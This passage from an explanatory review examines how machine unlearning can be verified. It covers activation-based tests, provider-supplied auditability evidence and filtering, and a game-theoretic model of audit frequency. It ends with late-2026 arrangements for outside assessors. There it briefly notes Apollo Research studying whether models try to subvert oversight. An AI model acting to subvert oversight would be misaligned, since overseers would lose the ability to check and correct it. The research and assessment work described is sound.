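- Representation shift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and the new list of activations.
- The neighbourhood persistence gap measures how many of the image's nearest neighbours in a reference set have changed. If each model has ten nearest neighbours for an image and six are the same, there are 14 different neighbours in total, and the gap is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57.
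- Manifold rank drop measures whether the image has become less similar to reference images with the same label, relative to how similar those are to one another.

For each measure, the auditor subtracts the average for the retained images from the average for the deleted ones, then uses a permutation test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. Suppose there are 200 images of each kind, and the representation shift averages 0.30 for the deleted images and 0.18 for the retained ones, a difference of 0.12. The auditor randomly reassigns the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times and recomputes the difference each time. If these random differences average zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the observed difference is six standard deviations above their average.

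The other three measures might give 4.1, 1.2 and 0.4. RUV uses the second-largest of the four values, here 4.1, so one unusual measure isn't enough to pass. It compares this value with the second-largest values from the random reassignments, and accepts the deletion if the real value is higher than, say, 95% of them.

In tests on three image datasets with six unlearning methods, including retraining, RUV accepted 98.9% of the unlearned models when the request covered a whole class and 94.9% when it covered individual images. It also rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions, but Zhou and colleagues had designed these to deceive output-based verifiers, so the result is only weak evidence of how RUV would perform against a provider who set out to deceive it.

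Without the control images, accuracy in one set of tests fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images. With them, RUV also rejected 93% to 99% of models that had changed for other reasons, such as further training on all the data. The test takes about four seconds for a small network.

### What passing the activation test means

The 98.9% and 94.9% accuracies measure how well RUV detects that somebody ran an unlearning method, not how well it detects that the method worked. Zhou and colleagues count RUV as correct when it accepts a model on which somebody ran any of the six unlearning methods, including SCRUB, which left most of the leakage in place in the Enron email experiment.

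In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues retrained models after removing only part of the data named in the request, then tested them against the full request.

| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole class | Accepted, individual images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

RUV is good at catching a provider who does nothing, but a provider who leaves a quarter of a class in the training data usually passes, because the permutation test only checks whether the model's behavior changed more on the deleted images than on the retained ones. A comparison with a retrained model could show whether it changed enough, but RUV is meant for cases where nobody has a retrained model.

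The test also needs many images. In the main experiments with individual images, each request covered a tenth of the training images. With one deleted image and one retained image, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so no result can be higher than 95% of the results from random assignments. Someone who asks a company to delete a single photograph therefore can't get an answer from this test.

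RUV needs no weights, gradients or training logs, but it needs both models and a runtime (the software that executes them) that reports their activations. Zhou and colleagues assume that the runtime accurately reports the activations of the model that the provider submitted. If the provider operates the runtime, it controls the reported activations as well as the model's answers. To guard against false reports, an independent party would have to run the models, or secure hardware would have to attest which program was running. Someone would also have to check that customers get answers from the submitted model.

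Even if the provider reports activations truthfully, they can't prove that a record was absent from training. The weights and the input determine the activations, and training can produce the same weights with or without the record.

### Evidence from the provider

A provider has access to both models, so it could produce evidence of deletion. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose judging unlearning methods for language models partly by whether they let the provider produce this evidence, a property they call auditability.

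For a question x and its correct answer y, which consists of T tokens, the provider computes

G(x, y) = (1/T) × Σ_t [log p_old(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p_new(y_t | x, y_<t)].

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new models assign to token y_t, given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. If the probability of every token in an erased answer falls from 0.8 under the old model to 0.1 under the new one, G is the logarithm of 8, about 2.08. If the probability of every token in a retained answer falls from 0.80 to 0.76, G is about 0.05.

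Auditability is the probability that a random answer from the forget set has a larger gap than a random one from the retain set. A value of 1 means a single threshold separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 means the gap is useless as evidence.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on the TOFU benchmark's invented authors. They measured auditability, forgetting, retained knowledge and privacy. Privacy here means that an outsider who sees only the new model's text can't tell which authors it has unlearned. None of the methods met all four criteria. The table shows three of them on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and higher is better in every column.

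| Method | Auditability | Privacy | Forgetting | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEU | 0.695 | 0.976 | 0.401 | 0.576 |
| DPO | 0.997 | 0.632 | 0.908 | 0.849 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.218 |

DPO trains the model to say that it doesn't know. NPO destroyed most of the knowledge that the model should have kept. CEU lowers the probability of the correct words. Tiwary and colleagues stopped CEU training after one pass over the data because longer training ruins the model. The short training may be why CEU left so little evidence.

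These results depend on the size of the model. A method called SatImp had an auditability of 0.755 on this model but 1.000 on one with 8 billion parameters. Tiwary and colleagues also tried four ways of measuring the gap and reported the best for each method. For GradDiff, three of the measures gave a perfect 1.0 and the fourth gave 0.0. A provider who can choose the measure after seeing the results can more easily produce favorable evidence, so the auditor should fix the measure in advance.

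Auditability is weak evidence that information has been removed, because it only measures how much the model's probabilities changed. A model that has learned to refuse a question can show a large change even if fine-tuning would bring the answer back. The person who asked for deletion can't check the calculation, since only the provider has the models from before and after unlearning. To repeat the calculation later, the provider must keep the old model, which still contains the information.

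### Evidence that reveals the deletion

Evidence of deletion can also reveal what was deleted. When asked which awards an erased author had won, the DPO model replied, "I'm not sure I can answer that." If a model makes up answers about people absent from its training data but won't answer questions about one particular person, outsiders can infer that this person was in the training data and that somebody wanted them removed.

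Tiwary and colleagues observed this conflict when they tried to improve auditability. Their first step, GapWiden, trains the new model until the gap reaches about 6 for erased answers, while keeping it close to zero for retained ones. A gap of 6 means that the average token is about 400 times less likely than before. This made the evidence nearly perfect, but it also helped outside attackers tell erased authors from unknown ones. The share of pairs they could tell apart rose from 61% to 76% for CEU and from 60% to 80% for gradient ascent.

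Their second step, GapVeil, hides the difference from users:

1. The old model drafts an answer.
2. Both models score the draft, and the system computes the gap.
3. If the gap is below a threshold, the user gets the draft.
4. Otherwise, the old model writes another draft without the content words of the rejected one. After three more attempts, the user gets the draft with the smallest gap, even if it is still above the threshold.

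With both steps, the eleven methods' average privacy score on the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.753 to 0.993 when they had to forget a tenth of the authors. Retained knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955, and auditability reached 0.997.

The privacy score overstates privacy because it treats an attack that does worse than chance as harmless. An attacker who notices this can reverse every guess. The paper's second measure accounts for this, and it shows that an attacker could still tell the authors apart in 61% to 65% of pairs.

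The more serious problem is that the old model, with all its information, still writes every answer. Tiwary and colleagues write that "generation relies entirely on the base model." The unlearned model only detects answers that the system should hold back. Retained knowledge improved so much because the damage from unlearning no longer affects what users read. But the system is therefore a filter in front of an unchanged model, and an auditability of 0.997 describes the filter's detector without showing that the system has lost the information. The erased answers would return if someone turned off the detector.

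This system may be acceptable if the provider promised only to keep the information from users, but the filter introduces errors. The old model correctly stated that the invented geologist Hina Ameen teaches at the University of Karachi. The filtered system replied that she has no ties to any educational institution. If she were real, the filter would have replaced a true statement with a false one. On a benchmark of news articles, the filter also blocked many answers it should have allowed, and average retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

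### How often to inspect

A provider may not want to give the access that internal tests require, and thorough deletion can make its model worse. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model this conflict as a game between a provider and an auditor.

The provider chooses ε, the parameter from certified unlearning, where a smaller value means more thorough deletion. The auditor chooses m, the number of tests. Each test costs c, and the provider pays a fine p if it fails any of them. In the main analysis, the probability of detection is

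D = 1 − e^(−mε).

Three tests catch a provider about 95% of the time when ε = 1, but only 26% of the time when ε = 0.1.

Thorough deletion reduces the model's quality, especially when a large share η of the training data has to go. The quality is

u(ε) = −Gη²/ε,

where G depends on the model. A provider who fails must also unlearn again, to a required level ε₀. The two sides therefore try to maximize

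provider: u(ε) − D × [p + u(ε) − u(ε₀)],

auditor: γ₁ × (pD − cm) − γ₂ × ε.

The weights γ₁ and γ₂ say how much the auditor cares about fine revenue minus costs, and about thorough deletion.

If neither side sees the other's choice in advance, there is exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. Solving the paper's equation with its settings (G = 2,000, c = 1 and ε₀ = 0.1) and a fine of 20 gives these results:

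| Share of data to delete | Provider's ε | Number of tests | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 4.6% | 0.136 | 7.4 | 63% |
| 25% | 0.176 | 7.1 | 72% |

As requests increase, the provider deletes less thoroughly to protect its model. The auditor responds at first with more tests, but eventually each test is so likely to catch the provider that the auditor can save money by running fewer. Lin and colleagues call this decline a paradox. It is tiny with these numbers, from 7.4 to 7.1 tests, and larger with a fine of 30, from 11.0 to 9.8.

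They suggest that the result may help explain why China's 2025 rules require less frequent audits while some EU countries have increased theirs. Two cases are very weak evidence, and many other differences between China and the EU could explain the contrast. Larger fines also have diminishing returns in the model, because each further improvement in deletion costs the provider more than the last.

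Lin and colleagues also find that an auditor always gets a higher payoff by announcing the number of tests in advance, since the announcement can influence what the provider does. But if the auditor gives enough weight to revenue, it announces fewer tests than it would otherwise run, and the provider deletes less thoroughly. The people who asked for deletion are not players in this game, and their interests count only through γ₂.

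The detection formula is the weakest part of Lin and colleagues' model. A certificate limits how much any test can detect, and they assume that the auditor's tests always reach this limit. In Sarmasarkar and colleagues' experiments, audits of certified methods often fell far short of it. The formula also treats the tests as independent, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the same model can share errors.

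Honest providers may also be fined. With about seven tests, a provider who exactly meets the required level of 0.1 still fails half the time. The main analysis also ignores false alarms. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, 30% of providers who have deleted everything will fail at least one of seven independent tests. A regulator who wants to punish providers for any failed test therefore needs tests with very few false alarms.

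The paper's experiment does little to settle these questions. It tested the assumed link between ε and quality on a small classifier trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, and did not involve real audits or providers.

### Access for outside assessors in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Some outside assessors also work inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. But Anthropic can redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent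 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Apollo's team of six, which is studying whether models try to subvert oversight, has four months and limited access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Checking a deletion request with RUV would require a different agreement that gives the assessor the old model, the new model and the deleted data.
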